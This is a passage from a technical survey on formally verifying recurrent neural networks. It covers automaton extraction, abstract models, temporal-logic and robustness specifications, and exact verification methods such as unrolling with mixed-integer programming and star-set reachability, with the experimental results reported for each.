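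The method also found faults that ordinary tests had missed. One network classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences of parentheses correctly, but the method found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. Another network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, but within a few seconds the method found that it accepted "25.net" as an address. However, the method could not extract a good automaton from the email network. After about three minutes it had proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to random.

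Each counterexample is a real disagreement, because the network has processed the sequence. Agreement between the two automata is much weaker evidence, since both can be wrong in the same way. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee that either one matches the network. In one of their 54 runs on random languages, the procedure accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

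Some networks behave in ways that no finite automaton can match exactly. With readings of 0.2 and 0.8, the alarm's hidden state works as a counter. After 1,000 high readings, it takes 997 low ones to silence the alarm, and an automaton with a fixed number of states cannot count arbitrarily far.

### Using the property to guide the search

Most proofs don't need an exact match. Khmelnitsky and colleagues check only whether the specification, written as a finite automaton, allows every sequence the network accepts. Many requirements in linear temporal logic can be written this way.

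Property-directed verification also uses L*, but checks each proposed automaton against the specification straight away. If the automaton accepts a forbidden sequence, the procedure runs the network on that sequence. If the network accepts it too, the procedure reports a real violation. Otherwise, L* uses the sequence to correct the automaton. If the automaton satisfies the specification, the procedure draws random sequences to look for any that the network accepts but the automaton rejects.

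Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this on 30 LSTM networks trained on random automata of up to 30 states, with 138 specifications in total. A network that had learned its automaton perfectly would have satisfied every specification. They compared the procedure with random testing and with extracting a complete automaton before checking it, and gave each method ten minutes per case.

| Method | Cases with a violation found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average number of membership queries |
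|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was much faster than extraction, and its counterexamples were far shorter than those from random testing. The automaton can also reveal a pattern behind an error. In one case, the sequence a, b, c, e formed a loop, and the network wrongly accepted every input that repeated this loop 1 to 100 times and then ended with one more e. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found repeating errors like this for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

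However, random testing found violations in more cases, so the property-directed method missed at least 13. In those cases, it must have either run out of time or declared the property satisfied.

A verdict of "satisfied" is only statistical. With the settings used, it gives at least 99.95% confidence that the network has less than a 0.05% chance of wrongly accepting a random sequence. That chance depends on how the sequences are drawn. If the sampler stops with probability 0.1 at each point, sequences average nine letters, and those of 73 letters or more have a combined probability below 0.05%. A network could wrongly accept all of these long sequences and still meet the guarantee, even though they may matter most for a system whose errors build up over time.

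The automaton can model the network poorly and still expose a fault. On seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, the property-directed method found violations with automata of two states, in 0.41 seconds on average. Extracting an automaton before checking took about 656 seconds and produced automata with 124 states on average.

### Abstract models of larger networks

L* needs a finite set of input symbols, so it suits letters better than sound or sensor readings. In *DeepStellar*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2019) used a different approach that works on much larger networks. They ran each network on its training data, recorded the hidden vectors and used principal component analysis to keep the few directions in which the vectors varied most. They then divided each direction into equal intervals, forming a grid of cells, and counted how often the network moved from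 one cell to another. The cells and these counts give a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each transition.

DeepStellar applied this method to two versions of the DeepSpeech speech recogniser, with hidden vectors of 4,096 and 2,048 numbers, and to two small networks that classify handwritten digits. The number of states depends on the user's settings. For the larger speech recogniser, two directions with five intervals each gave 26 states, while six directions with 40 intervals gave 15.8 million. DeepStellar detected 97% of deliberately manipulated images and 89% of manipulated recordings by comparing the paths that inputs took through the chain.

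Du and colleagues describe the chain as an over-approximation, but it over-approximates only the runs they observed. A run outside the training data may reach cells or make transitions that the chain lacks. Two vectors in the same cell can also differ in the directions that the analysis dropped. A safety proof for the chain therefore does not prove that the network is safe.

Du, Li and colleagues (2020) designed a successor, Marble, to estimate robustness. It measures how often random replacements of an input, such as swapping a word for a synonym, leave the output unchanged, and groups hidden vectors with similar results into one abstract state. For example, if replacements give a positive classification with probability 2/3 at two vectors and 1/3 at a third, a state containing all three has an average of 5/9. If the individual values differ too much from the average, Marble splits the state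 and repeats the process.

On six networks that classified news titles, toxic comments or sentiment, Marble took 0.03 seconds per input on average, compared with 52.8 minutes for POPQORN, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds. But Marble only estimates how often a random change alters the network's decision, and such an estimate cannot rule out rare changes that do.

*LUNA* (2023) later extended abstract models to large language models, and *DeepCover* (2024) used them to predict errors while a network is running. *DeepSeer* (2023) cites earlier work in which abstract states gave the same prediction as the original network on 97% of test data. That is useful for debugging, but a proof about the abstract model might not hold for the original network on the remaining 3% or on inputs outside the test set.

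### Extraction since 2025

Recent work has removed some of the older restrictions. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata from networks with very large or infinite input alphabets. These automata can label a transition with a set of inputs, such as a range of sensor readings, instead of a single symbol. The algorithm learns from recorded runs, so a proof about the extracted automaton still needs a separate check that the automaton covers the network's other runs.

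*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a stricter rule for combining states. It gives each input sequence its own state and merges two states when their hidden vectors are the same. This loses nothing, because the network responds to later inputs in the same way from identical vectors. Vectors that are merely close may move apart as the network processes more input, so merging them requires a bound on how far the update can separate them.

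*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes the network's architecture and training so that its hidden vectors are easier to cluster. A transducer is an automaton that also produces output. For each cluster and input symbol, the method keeps the most common transition, and it splits clusters to resolve conflicts. Discarding rare transitions makes sense when the aim is an accurate transducer, but it would be unsafe for verifying the original network, because a discarded transition could be the one that leads to a failure.

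Engineers can avoid having to show that a proof carries over to the network by deploying the automaton instead. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents that act under partial observation. It trains a recurrent network, then builds a finite-state controller whose decisions match the network's as closely as possible on sampled runs. Given a finite model of the environment, a model checker can explore the controller and the environment together, which preserves the link between memory and surroundings that the robot in the corridor depended on. The proof applies to the controller even where its decisions differ from the network's, although those differences affect how well it performs. The approach relies on there being a small controller that performs nearly as well as the best possible one. According to the paper, such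 controllers often exist even for challenging problems, but a particular problem may not have one.

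## What should count as correct behaviour over time?

Verifying a system requires a rule that separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones, even when every state the system can reach is known. Such rules are scarce because engineers tend to use neural networks for tasks that nobody could reduce to rules. For example, no formula separates pictures of pedestrians from all other pictures, so a pedestrian detector can't be checked against one.

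### Why the specification is usually missing

Some requirements apply to all conventional software. For example, a program that follows a null pointer (a reference to nothing) is faulty whatever its purpose, as *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) notes. Neural networks have hardly any such requirements. Local robustness comes closest, but a classifier cannot have it at every input. The decision has to change somewhere between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, and near that point a tiny disturbance changes it.

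Requirements for whole systems are easier to find. Road and air regulations contain many, although in everyday language, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reviews several attempts to formalise them. One team that worked on German overtaking rules first had to decide what it means to endanger a following driver. Another team formalised three short passages of the Rules of the Air, a document of some 15,000 words, for an unmanned aircraft. One passage requires aircraft approaching each other head-on to turn right. This rule specifies what the aircraft should do, but not what a network inside it should output for a given camera image. According to Sogokon and colleagues, neural components typically have no specification, even when a temporal formula specifies the overall system.

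The most common substitute for a specification is labelled data. The verifier checks that the network keeps its decision near examples whose correct answer is known, so it does not cover inputs that resemble no example. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) points out that a better verification technique does not remove this limitation. It proposes using activation patterns instead, which record the neurons that are on or off for inputs of a certain class and are mined from the network and its training data. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests using a second trained network as the reference. For instance, a network that recognises stop signs could determine when a car's steering network must output "decelerate". A third option is to infer properties from observed behaviour, as in the methods Ernst and colleagues developed for conventional software.

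Each substitute can repeat the errors of its source. A property inferred from a network's behaviour may describe a fault that the network has had since training. If the stop-sign recogniser misses a sign covered in snow, the specification does not require the car to brake for it. These problems arise even when time is ignored. "Decelerate" may be the right answer for one frame, but the car has to keep slowing down after the sign has left the camera's view, and eventually it has to drive on.

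### How much may a sequence change?

For a single image, local robustness needs one number, the radius ε within which each pixel may vary. For a sequence, the definition must also specify how the disturbance can be spread over time. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) lets each of the m input frames vary by up to ε, independently of the others. Alternatively, a single limit can apply to the total disturbance across all the inputs.

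The alarm from the first section shows how far these definitions differ. Its hidden state accumulates the excess of its readings over 0.5, and the alarm sounds when that state exceeds 1. Fifty readings of exactly 0.5 leave the state at 0. The table shows the effect of several permitted disturbances.

| Permitted disturbance | Largest total change over 50 readings | Can the alarm sound? |
|---|---|---|
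| Up to 0.1 at every step | 5 | Yes, from step 11 |
| Changes that add up to at most 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| Changes whose squares add up to at most 0.1² | 0.71 | No |
| One reading replaced by any value from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | No |

The first three rows all use 0.1, so "robust to 0.1" means little without the definition and the length of the sequence. With a budget per step, the permitted total grows in proportion to the length. With the sum of squares, it grows with the square root of the length (0.1 × √50 ≈ 0.71 for 50 readings), and the alarm can sound once there are 101 readings. With the shared sum, the permitted total is the same at any length.

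The same difference appears in the bound that Ko and colleagues derive for a recurrent classifier. The disturbance raises their upper limit on an output by

ε‖a₁‖ + ε‖a₂‖ + … + ε‖aₘ‖,

where aₖ contains the weights of frame k in the linear bound, and ‖aₖ‖ measures how strongly that frame can influence it. If the frames shared a budget of ε for the sum of their changes, the largest of these terms would replace the whole sum, because the worst disturbance would spend everything on the most influential frame.

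The appropriate definition depends on the application. Camera noise affects every frame, whereas a change to a text is least noticeable when it affects few words. Ko and colleagues therefore also measure robustness to changes in a single frame. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) does the same in one comparison but otherwise disturbs all frames together, on the grounds that an attacker can normally alter the entire input. Robustness to a change in any single frame does not guarantee robustness to changes in all of them together. For example, the alarm withstands changes to any one or two readings, but three readings of 1 among the fifty take its state to 1.5.

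In the frame-by-frame comparison, verifiers certified smaller disturbances for early frames than for later ones. This may be because early frames have more influence on the classification, or because their bounds are looser, since a disturbance to an early frame passes through more updates. The certified radii alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Another choice is whether disturbances at different times are independent. If each frame has its own radius, one reading may be 0.1 too high and the next 0.1 too low. A badly calibrated sensor adds the same error every time. Consider a network that outputs the difference between two successive readings. Independent errors of up to 0.1 can shift its output by 0.2, but a constant error cancels out. For the alarm, a constant error of 0.1 is the worst case. A proof for independent errors also covers constant ones, but the attempt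 to prove it may fail because of an error pattern that the sensor never produces. An engineer who knows how the sensor behaves can rule out such patterns by adding a constraint, for example that the error changes by at most 0.01 per step.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, an attacker may choose each disturbance after seeing how the agent reacted to the last one. If the agent is deterministic, a proof that covers every possible sequence of disturbances already covers this attacker. Adaptation matters when the agent adds random noise to its observations as a defence, because the attacker can respond to the noise. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers adaptive attackers, but assumes that they alter each frame only once, when it first appears. Without this assumption, if an agent looks at its last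 four frames at every step, an attacker would have four chances to alter the same frame.

### Distances between strings

Text, program code and DNA sequences consist of symbols, and adding 0.1 to a letter is meaningless. Counting the positions where two strings differ doesn't work well either. The strings 10101010 and 01010101 differ in all eight positions, but deleting the first 1 from the first string and appending a 1 produces the second. Their edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, is 2. Edit distance also works for strings of different lengths.

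A small edit to a string can change its correct label, however. Removing "not" from a sentence can reverse its meaning, whereas a picture that still looks the same to a person should keep its label. A robustness specification for strings therefore needs a reference for which edited strings should keep their label. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a finite automaton as this reference. The network fails at a string x if some string within the permitted edit distance has the same label as x according to the automaton, but a different one according to the network.

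They tested this definition on the Tomita grammars, seven standard rules for strings of 0s and 1s whose correct automata are known. Only three of the rules were suitable. One of the others accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, so any single edit to an accepted string produces a string the rule rejects, which leaves no permitted disturbance. Grammar 3 requires every odd-length run of 1s to be followed by an even-length run of 0s. It accepts 100 but not 10, so deleting one 0 can change the label, although many other edits preserve it.

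Wang and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network on short strings, then drew random strings of length 200 that each network classified correctly and allowed one edit. Two of the architectures never failed. On strings that grammar 3 accepts, the simplest architecture, an Elman network, withstood the edits for only about 4%, while the other four withstood them for all. The lowest result in any other test was 96%. A binary string of length 200 has at most about 600 neighbours at distance 1, few enough for a computer to check every one. But the strings were a random sample, so even a score of 100% leaves other strings untested.

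It is hard to tell from a single number how many edits a specification should permit. Wang and colleagues propose an average edit distance, which measures how many edits separate strings with one label from the nearest string with the other. For the grammar that accepts only strings of 1s, this average is 4 at length 14. The average doesn't show that rejected strings are about seven edits from the accepted one on average, while a single edit to the accepted string produces a rejected one.

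Nobody has a correct automaton to serve as the reference for natural language. Wang and colleagues suggest extracting one from the network. For one architecture, they obtained the correct automaton in 75% of attempts on average, but in only 50% for grammar 3. Checking the network against an extracted automaton also cannot reveal a mistake that was carried over from the network during extraction.

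### Requirements in temporal logic

Robustness concerns how the output changes when the input does. Many other requirements concern what the system does over a whole run, such as reaching a destination or never entering a forbidden area. Engineers have long written such requirements for conventional systems in linear temporal logic. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called for a comparable language for neural networks and named the lack of specifications for learned models as the main obstacle.

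Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, use a version of the logic for agents that have memory and act in an environment. Its simplest statements are linear inequalities of the form

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₘxₘ ≤ d,

where x₁ to xₘ are real numbers that describe the environment, such as positions and angles, and the c's and d are constants. "Not", "and" and "or" combine these statements, and temporal operators relate them to later steps.

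| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ○φ | φ holds at the next step |
| □φ | φ holds now and at every later step |
| ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| ψ U φ | φ holds now or later, and ψ holds at every step before that |

A system satisfies a formula if every run from every permitted starting state satisfies it. An operator with a limit, such as ◇≤ₖ, covers only the current step and the next k steps, so it is shorthand for a finite list of cases. For example, ◇≤₂φ means φ ∨ ○φ ∨ ○○φ, or "φ holds now, at the next step or at the one after".

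Suppose p is the distance in metres of a taxiing aircraft from the centre line, positive to the left and negative to the right. Here are three requirements in this logic:

- Always stay within 10 metres of the centre line: □(p ≤ 10 ∧ −p ≤ 10).
- Come within 1 metre of it in at most 20 steps: ◇≤₂₀(p ≤ 1 ∧ −p ≤ 1).
- After drifting more than 5 metres away, return soon: □(|p| > 5 → ◇≤₅ |p| ≤ 5).

Each formula is short, but it is easy to write one that doesn't mean what you intended. The first needs two inequalities, since p ≤ 10 alone would let the aircraft leave the runway on the right. Hosseini and colleagues print a formula with this gap for a cart that balances a pole. It limits the pole's angle in only one direction, so a pole that fell the other way would satisfy it. This may only be a misprint, but a sound verifier would accept such a formula and could return a valid proof of the wrong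 property.

The aircraft can meet the requirement to come within 1 metre without staying there. In another example, a pendulum must eventually reach an upright position, which it does even if it swings over the top and down the other side. The formula ◇□φ holds only if the system eventually reaches the desired state and remains in it. Reversing the operators gives □◇φ, which allows the system to leave that state as long as it always returns.

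In the third requirement, somebody had to define "soon" as within five steps. Without a limit, the aircraft could return after an hour and still comply. Even with the limit, it can comply while repeatedly spending five steps outside the 5-metre band and one step inside, for as long as it taxis. An engineer can rule out these repeated swings by requiring the system to enter a steady region within a certain time and never leave it. Sogokon and colleagues write this kind of requirement as a formula for an oil drill, where the bit can damage the pipes by repeatedly sticking and coming free.

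Some everyday requirements produce formulas that few people could check by eye. In one of Sogokon and colleagues' examples, a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. The formula for this requirement contains many nested "until" operators. Tools such as NASA's FRET let engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English and translate them automatically. This reduces notation errors, but engineers still have to decide what vague words such as "soon" mean.

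Linear temporal logic also evaluates each run separately, so it cannot express requirements that compare runs. Whether a robot took the shortest route depends on the other routes it could have taken. Robustness across all inputs also compares runs, because it requires any two similar input sequences to produce similar outputs. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) reports that the languages for specifying properties of networks had the same limit in early 2024. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB has since relaxed it. These languages also could not in general include the rescaling of inputs, so a user could not state a limit in metres if the network expected values between 0 and 1.

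### Why the formulas describe the environment

None of the formulas above mentions the network's hidden state. Hosseini and colleagues say they could easily add it to the logic but are not interested in reasoning about it. An aircraft has to stay on the runway however its network stores memory. Leaving the hidden state out also lets engineers reuse the formulas after they retrain the network or replace it with one that has a different memory. The verifier still has to track the hidden state, because it influences the agent's next action and therefore the environment.

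Formulas about the environment require a model of it. In the framework of Hosseini and colleagues, the user supplies the possible starting states, a function that determines what each agent observes, and a transition relation that lists every possible next state given the current state and the agents' actions. The relation can allow several next states, so the model can account for wind and other influences that nobody can predict exactly.

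A proof depends heavily on this relation. Suppose the aircraft's controller halves its distance from the centre line at each step, and the wind then moves it by up to 0.5 metres, so that

p(t+1) = 0.5 p(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.5.

If a controller halves a system's distance from a line at each step and gusts then move it by up to 0.5 metres, a system that starts within 1 metre of the line stays within 1 metre forever, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1. If gusts can move it by 0.8 metres, it can reach 1.3 metres after a single step. A proof that assumes weaker wind than actually occurs is useless in practice, but assuming too much wind can make a safe controller impossible to verify. The solver must also be able to handle the model. Hosseini and colleagues use piecewise linear models and replace the trigonometric functions in their test environments with approximations, so their results hold for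 the approximated environments.

Speech recognisers and text classifiers do not act on an environment that a formula could describe, so their specifications must refer to inputs and outputs. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* treats a requirement as a set of permitted sequences and learns an automaton for the forbidden sequences that the network accepts. If the method finds no such sequence, it gives only a statistical guarantee, as property-directed verification does.

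In *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2020) define properties specific to recurrent networks. State properties concern single states, and temporal properties concern whole runs. They checked two networks that predict the next character of a text. Both satisfied the state properties better than the temporal ones, but neither did well enough to count as safe. The temporal properties also took more work to check, requiring random sampling of up to 20% of the possible computations.

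### From a safe system to a correct network

"No collision" is a clear requirement for a vehicle, but it doesn't determine what the network should output at any one step. Suppose an obstacle is four steps ahead, the vehicle moves one metre left or right at each step, and it must end up at least two metres to either side to avoid a collision. Steering left four times or right four times is safe, but alternating between left and right leads to a collision. A verifier that only checks each step against the rule "never go straight on" would accept the alternating run.

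A stricter rule for each step can close this gap. "Always steer left" guarantees safety, but it rejects a network that always passes on the right and is just as safe. "Keep to the side you are already on" admits both networks, but it refers to the vehicle's position, so a verifier can no longer check it from the network's output alone. Seshia and co-workers, as reported by Sogokon and colleagues, argue that engineers should start from the system's specification and try to derive one for each component. As the obstacle example shows, a derived rule may be sufficient for safety without being necessary, so a network that breaks it may still be safe.

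Errors that are harmless at each step can also accumulate. A proof may show that the network's steering error is at most 0.1 metres per step, but 50 such errors in the same direction add up to 5 metres unless later commands correct them, which depends on the closed loop.

Research on reinforcement learning has certified both individual actions and total reward. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes earlier work that proves none of the agent's actions changes if the disturbance at every step stays within a fixed budget. The total reward then stays the same too. This condition is stricter than necessary, since an agent may choose a different action and still do well. The paper therefore certifies the total reward directly and lets some actions change, which allows guarantees for larger disturbances. Total reward is also an imperfect specification, because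 an agent that performs perfectly for 99 steps and crashes at the 100th may still collect most of the reward unless the penalty for crashing is large enough.

Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, encountered the specification problem with a much simpler system. They built a small robotic car that follows a track made of Lego road plates. Its network has no memory. It has about 234,000 parameters and computes the coordinates of the track's centre from an image of 112 × 112 pixels. The team collected 385 images and chose local robustness as the property to verify, meaning that a slight change to an image should move the computed point only slightly.

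Bukhari and colleagues could not prove even this. When each pixel of an example image could vary by 0.001 on a normalised scale, one tool bounded the horizontal coordinate only to between 9 and 107, which is most of the image's width. With a variation of 0.01, the range covered the entire image. Training the network to satisfy the property did not tighten the ranges. They interpret these ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but over-approximate bounds can be wide even for a stable network. Of four other verifiers, three returned errors and one returned "unknown", partly because they did not support all of the network's layers.

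The first problem Bukhari and colleagues list among their lessons is that a network should be robust on images of the track, not on all possible images, but nobody could specify which images those are. Better tools would not have solved this. In practice, verification is therefore limited to the neighbourhoods of images already in the data set and gives no real guarantee for new ones. Even a proof for all 385 images would not show that the car stays on the track, because the property compares the network's outputs for nearly identical images and does not include the motors or the car's next position.

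## What does it cost to unroll a recurrent network and verify it exactly?

If a specification covers a fixed number of time steps, engineers can unroll a recurrent network into a feed-forward one and check it with a standard verifier. The conversion is exact, but each time step adds another copy of every hidden neuron, and an exact search may have to consider both the active and inactive cases of each copy.

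### Unrolling step by step

The alarm from the first section has one hidden neuron. Unrolled over three steps, with one copy of the update for each reading, it becomes:

h₁ = ReLU(0 + x₁ − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(h₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

h₃ = ReLU(h₂ + x₃ − 0.5)

The result is a feed-forward network with three inputs and three neurons in a row. It has no loop, because h₁, h₂ and h₃ are now separate neurons with the same weights.

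Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues prove in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019) that a recurrent ReLU network and its unrolled version agree on every input sequence of the chosen length. Unrolling therefore adds no over-approximation. However, the alarm unrolled for three steps has no input for a fourth reading, so a proof about it covers only those three steps.

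In a network with several hidden neurons, later inputs must also be carried forward to the copy of the network that uses them. Akintunde and colleagues compare two ways to do this. "Input on Start" multiplies every input by the input weights at the start and carries the results forward. "Input on Demand" carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one at the time step that uses it. Both are correct, but Input on Start carries more numbers if the hidden layer is wider than the input. Their test network has 16 hidden neurons and only two inputs, so Input on Start carries eight times as many numbers for each later input.

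### How many cases are there?

Unrolling a layer of 128 hidden ReLUs over 32 steps produces 128 × 32 = 4,096 ReLUs. If each could be on or off independently, there would be 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ patterns, or about 10¹²³³.

Most of these patterns may be impossible. If six copies of the alarm receive readings between 0.6 and 0.7, every neuron is always on, and verification takes a single linear programme. If the readings lie between 0 and 0.7, each neuron can be on or off, and all 2⁶ = 64 patterns can occur. The verifier only has to split on unstable neurons, whose input can be positive or negative within the input set. Their number depends on how much the inputs vary as well as on the size of the network.

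Akintunde and colleagues hand the cases to a solver for mixed-integer linear programmes, which are linear programmes in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z between l and u, the standard encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints on the output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable and needs no δ. The limits l and u usually come from bound propagation. Loose limits don't make the answer wrong, but they can make a stable neuron look unstable and so lengthen the search.

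### The first closed-loop experiments

Akintunde and colleagues knew of no earlier method for verifying agents controlled by recurrent networks. They tested theirs, a tool called RNSVerify, on a simulated pendulum that an agent tries to keep upright by pushing it left or right at each step. The pendulum starts upright or leaning up to about 3° to the right, and may already be moving further right. RNSVerify checks whether it can be more than a given angle to the left of vertical after n steps. A small ReLU network models the pendulum's physics.

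With Input on Demand and an angle of 18°, the solver took 0.004 seconds for one step, 2.2 seconds for four and 32 seconds for seven, but only 0.7 seconds for eight. This is probably because the property fails at eight steps, so the solver could stop at the first counterexample instead of having to exclude every case. Input on Start took 693 seconds for the same eight-step query.

In one counterexample found by such a check, the agent lets the pendulum fall instead of balancing it. The pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the agent pushes it to the left three times in a row. By the third step it leans just over 2.6° to the left, beyond the query's limit of π/70 radians (about 2.57°).

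The solver's problem grew much faster than the number of steps. With Input on Demand, one step needed 273 variables and eight steps needed 4,970, or 18 times as many. Part of the reason is that the agent's action at each step depends on everything it has observed so far, and the procedure adds a new unrolling from the first observation for every step. Eight steps therefore involve 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer, although eight would be enough to hold all the hidden states.

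### Reusing the previous hidden state

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, removed this duplication with a recursive encoding. The constraints for step t reuse the hidden state from the constraints for step t − 1, so each step adds one copy of the network and one of the environment.

Hosseini and colleagues extended the encoding to several agents and more complex temporal formulas. They prove that the number of variables grows at most linearly with the number of steps, with t steps needing at most t + 1 times as many variables as the description of a single step. They also prove that the method can settle every question with a fixed horizon, given enough time. However, the solving time can still grow exponentially, because each additional yes/no variable can double the number of cases.

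To reduce the number of cases, they run bound propagation first and use it to fix every neuron that it shows to be stable. Their example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z(t) = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z(t−1)), with z(0) = 0.

Suppose z must be at most 2 after three steps. Interval arithmetic puts y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so its upper limit for z rises by 1 at each step and reaches 3, which is too loose to prove the requirement. But the bounds also show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ equals x₁ + x₂ and needs no yes/no variable. Over three steps, this leaves six such variables instead of nine, and 64 patterns instead of 512. The exact solver can then use the fact that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs. y₁ − y₂ equals −2x₁ if x₂ is at least x₁, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. It is never positive, so z stays at 0 at every step.

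Hosseini and colleagues compared three versions on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a craft between two flags in uncertain wind. The agent had two recurrent layers of 32 neurons each. They asked whether the craft's angle stays below a given limit after t steps, and allowed each attempt up to 10,000 seconds. The table gives the times for a limit of 6°.

| Steps | Unrolling (RNSVerify) | Recursive encoding | Recursive encoding with bounds |
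|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 7 | Timed out | 148 s | 101 s |
| 10 | Timed out | 1,392 s | 396 s |

The recursive encoding made the largest difference. At five steps it was about 110 times as fast as RNSVerify, which never finished a query of six steps or more. Bound propagation alone proved the property almost instantly for up to three steps. Beyond three steps, it could only help the exact solver by fixing neuron states. Hosseini and colleagues describe the speed-up from this at longer horizons as about tenfold, but their figures for ten steps show a factor of 3.5 to 4.

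Other tests show how quickly verification time can rise. In Simple Spread, two or four agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Each agent had two recurrent layers of eight neurons, and verification time grew almost exponentially as the horizon increased to nine steps. In a pendulum task, the agent had to swing the pendulum upright eventually. With one recurrent layer of 20 neurons, three searches to a depth of 20 steps took between 5,314 and 6,903 seconds. When the 20 neurons were split into two layers of ten, three of the four searches timed out. Even a search that finishes may not give an answer, because the pendulum could still swing upright after the last step checked.

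### Star sets

Some methods avoid building a long network by starting with the set of possible hidden states, computing the set for the next step, and repeating. The result is exact only if the description of each set records how the hidden state depends on the inputs, which separate lower and upper limits on each hidden unit do not.

Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, use star sets. A star set contains all points of the form

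c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ,

where the centre c and the directions v₁ to vₘ are fixed vectors, and the coefficients α₁ to αₘ may take any values that satisfy a stored list of linear constraints. A weighted sum changes only the centre and the directions. A new input adds its own directions and coefficients. If a ReLU is unstable, the set splits in two, and each part gets one more constraint.

For the alarm, let α₁ and α₂ be the first two readings, each between 0 and 0.7. The possible hidden states are then as follows.

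| Step | Hidden state | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | α₁ ≤ 0.5 |
| 1 | α₁ − 0.5 | α₁ ≥ 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | α₁ ≤ 0.5 and α₂ ≤ 0.5 |
| 2 | α₂ − 0.5 | α₁ ≤ 0.5 and α₂ ≥ 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | α₁ ≥ 0.5 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 |
| 2 | α₁ + α₂ − 1 | α₁ ≥ 0.5 and α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1 |

There are now four sets instead of two. The constraints record which readings lead to which state, so if a set overlaps the unsafe region, the verifier can use them to identify every input sequence that causes the failure, whereas an ordinary solver returns only one.

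Avoiding building the unrolled network does not change the worst case. Tran and colleagues show that after T steps, the method can produce 2^(Tn+p) sets for a network with n hidden neurons and p outputs, one for each on/off pattern of the unrolled network. It saves time because it extends existing sets instead of starting again for each horizon, and because it splits a set only where a neuron is unstable.

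They measured the growth on a small speaker-recognition network with one recurrent layer, using 25 random inputs that each stayed constant over time. They then let the inputs vary by up to 0.01. After 20 steps, ten inputs still needed only a single set and the check took at most 0.03 seconds, but input 24 behaved very differently.

| Steps | Sets for input 24 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.05 s |
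| 10 | 34 | 1.2 s |
| 15 | 377 | 19 s |
| 20 | 4,181 | 378 s |

The number of sets grew about elevenfold every five steps, or by a factor of 1.6 per step. At that rate, 50 steps would produce almost eight billion sets. Two of the 25 inputs accounted for 87% of the total time at 20 steps, so the average time is a poor predictor of how long the next query will take. On average, the method was about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 steps.

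The exact results also show that a proof for a long horizon may not hold for a shorter one, because each query checks only whether the network still identifies the same speaker after the last step. Input 2 has a counterexample at 10 steps but none at 5, 15 or 20. An engineer who wants the answer to be stable throughout has to check every step. At 20 steps, Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs, although the invariant-based tool of Jacoby and colleagues had reported proofs for all 25.

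### What relaxation buys

To stop the sets from multiplying, Tran and colleagues can replace the two cases of an unstable ReLU with the triangle that encloses both. Its upper edge is the upper line that bound propagation uses, and its lower edges are y = 0 and y = z. One star set is then enough, but it over-approximates, so an overlap with the unsafe region may not be a real failure. Each triangle requires l and u, the limits on the neuron's input. The tool can calculate them by solving two linear programmes per neuron, or estimate them more quickly from the limits on the coefficients, which gives larger triangles and weaker proofs.

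Tran and colleagues tested both options on larger speaker-recognition networks, in which five ordinary layers of 32 ReLUs follow the recurrent part. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs they proved robust and the average time per input.

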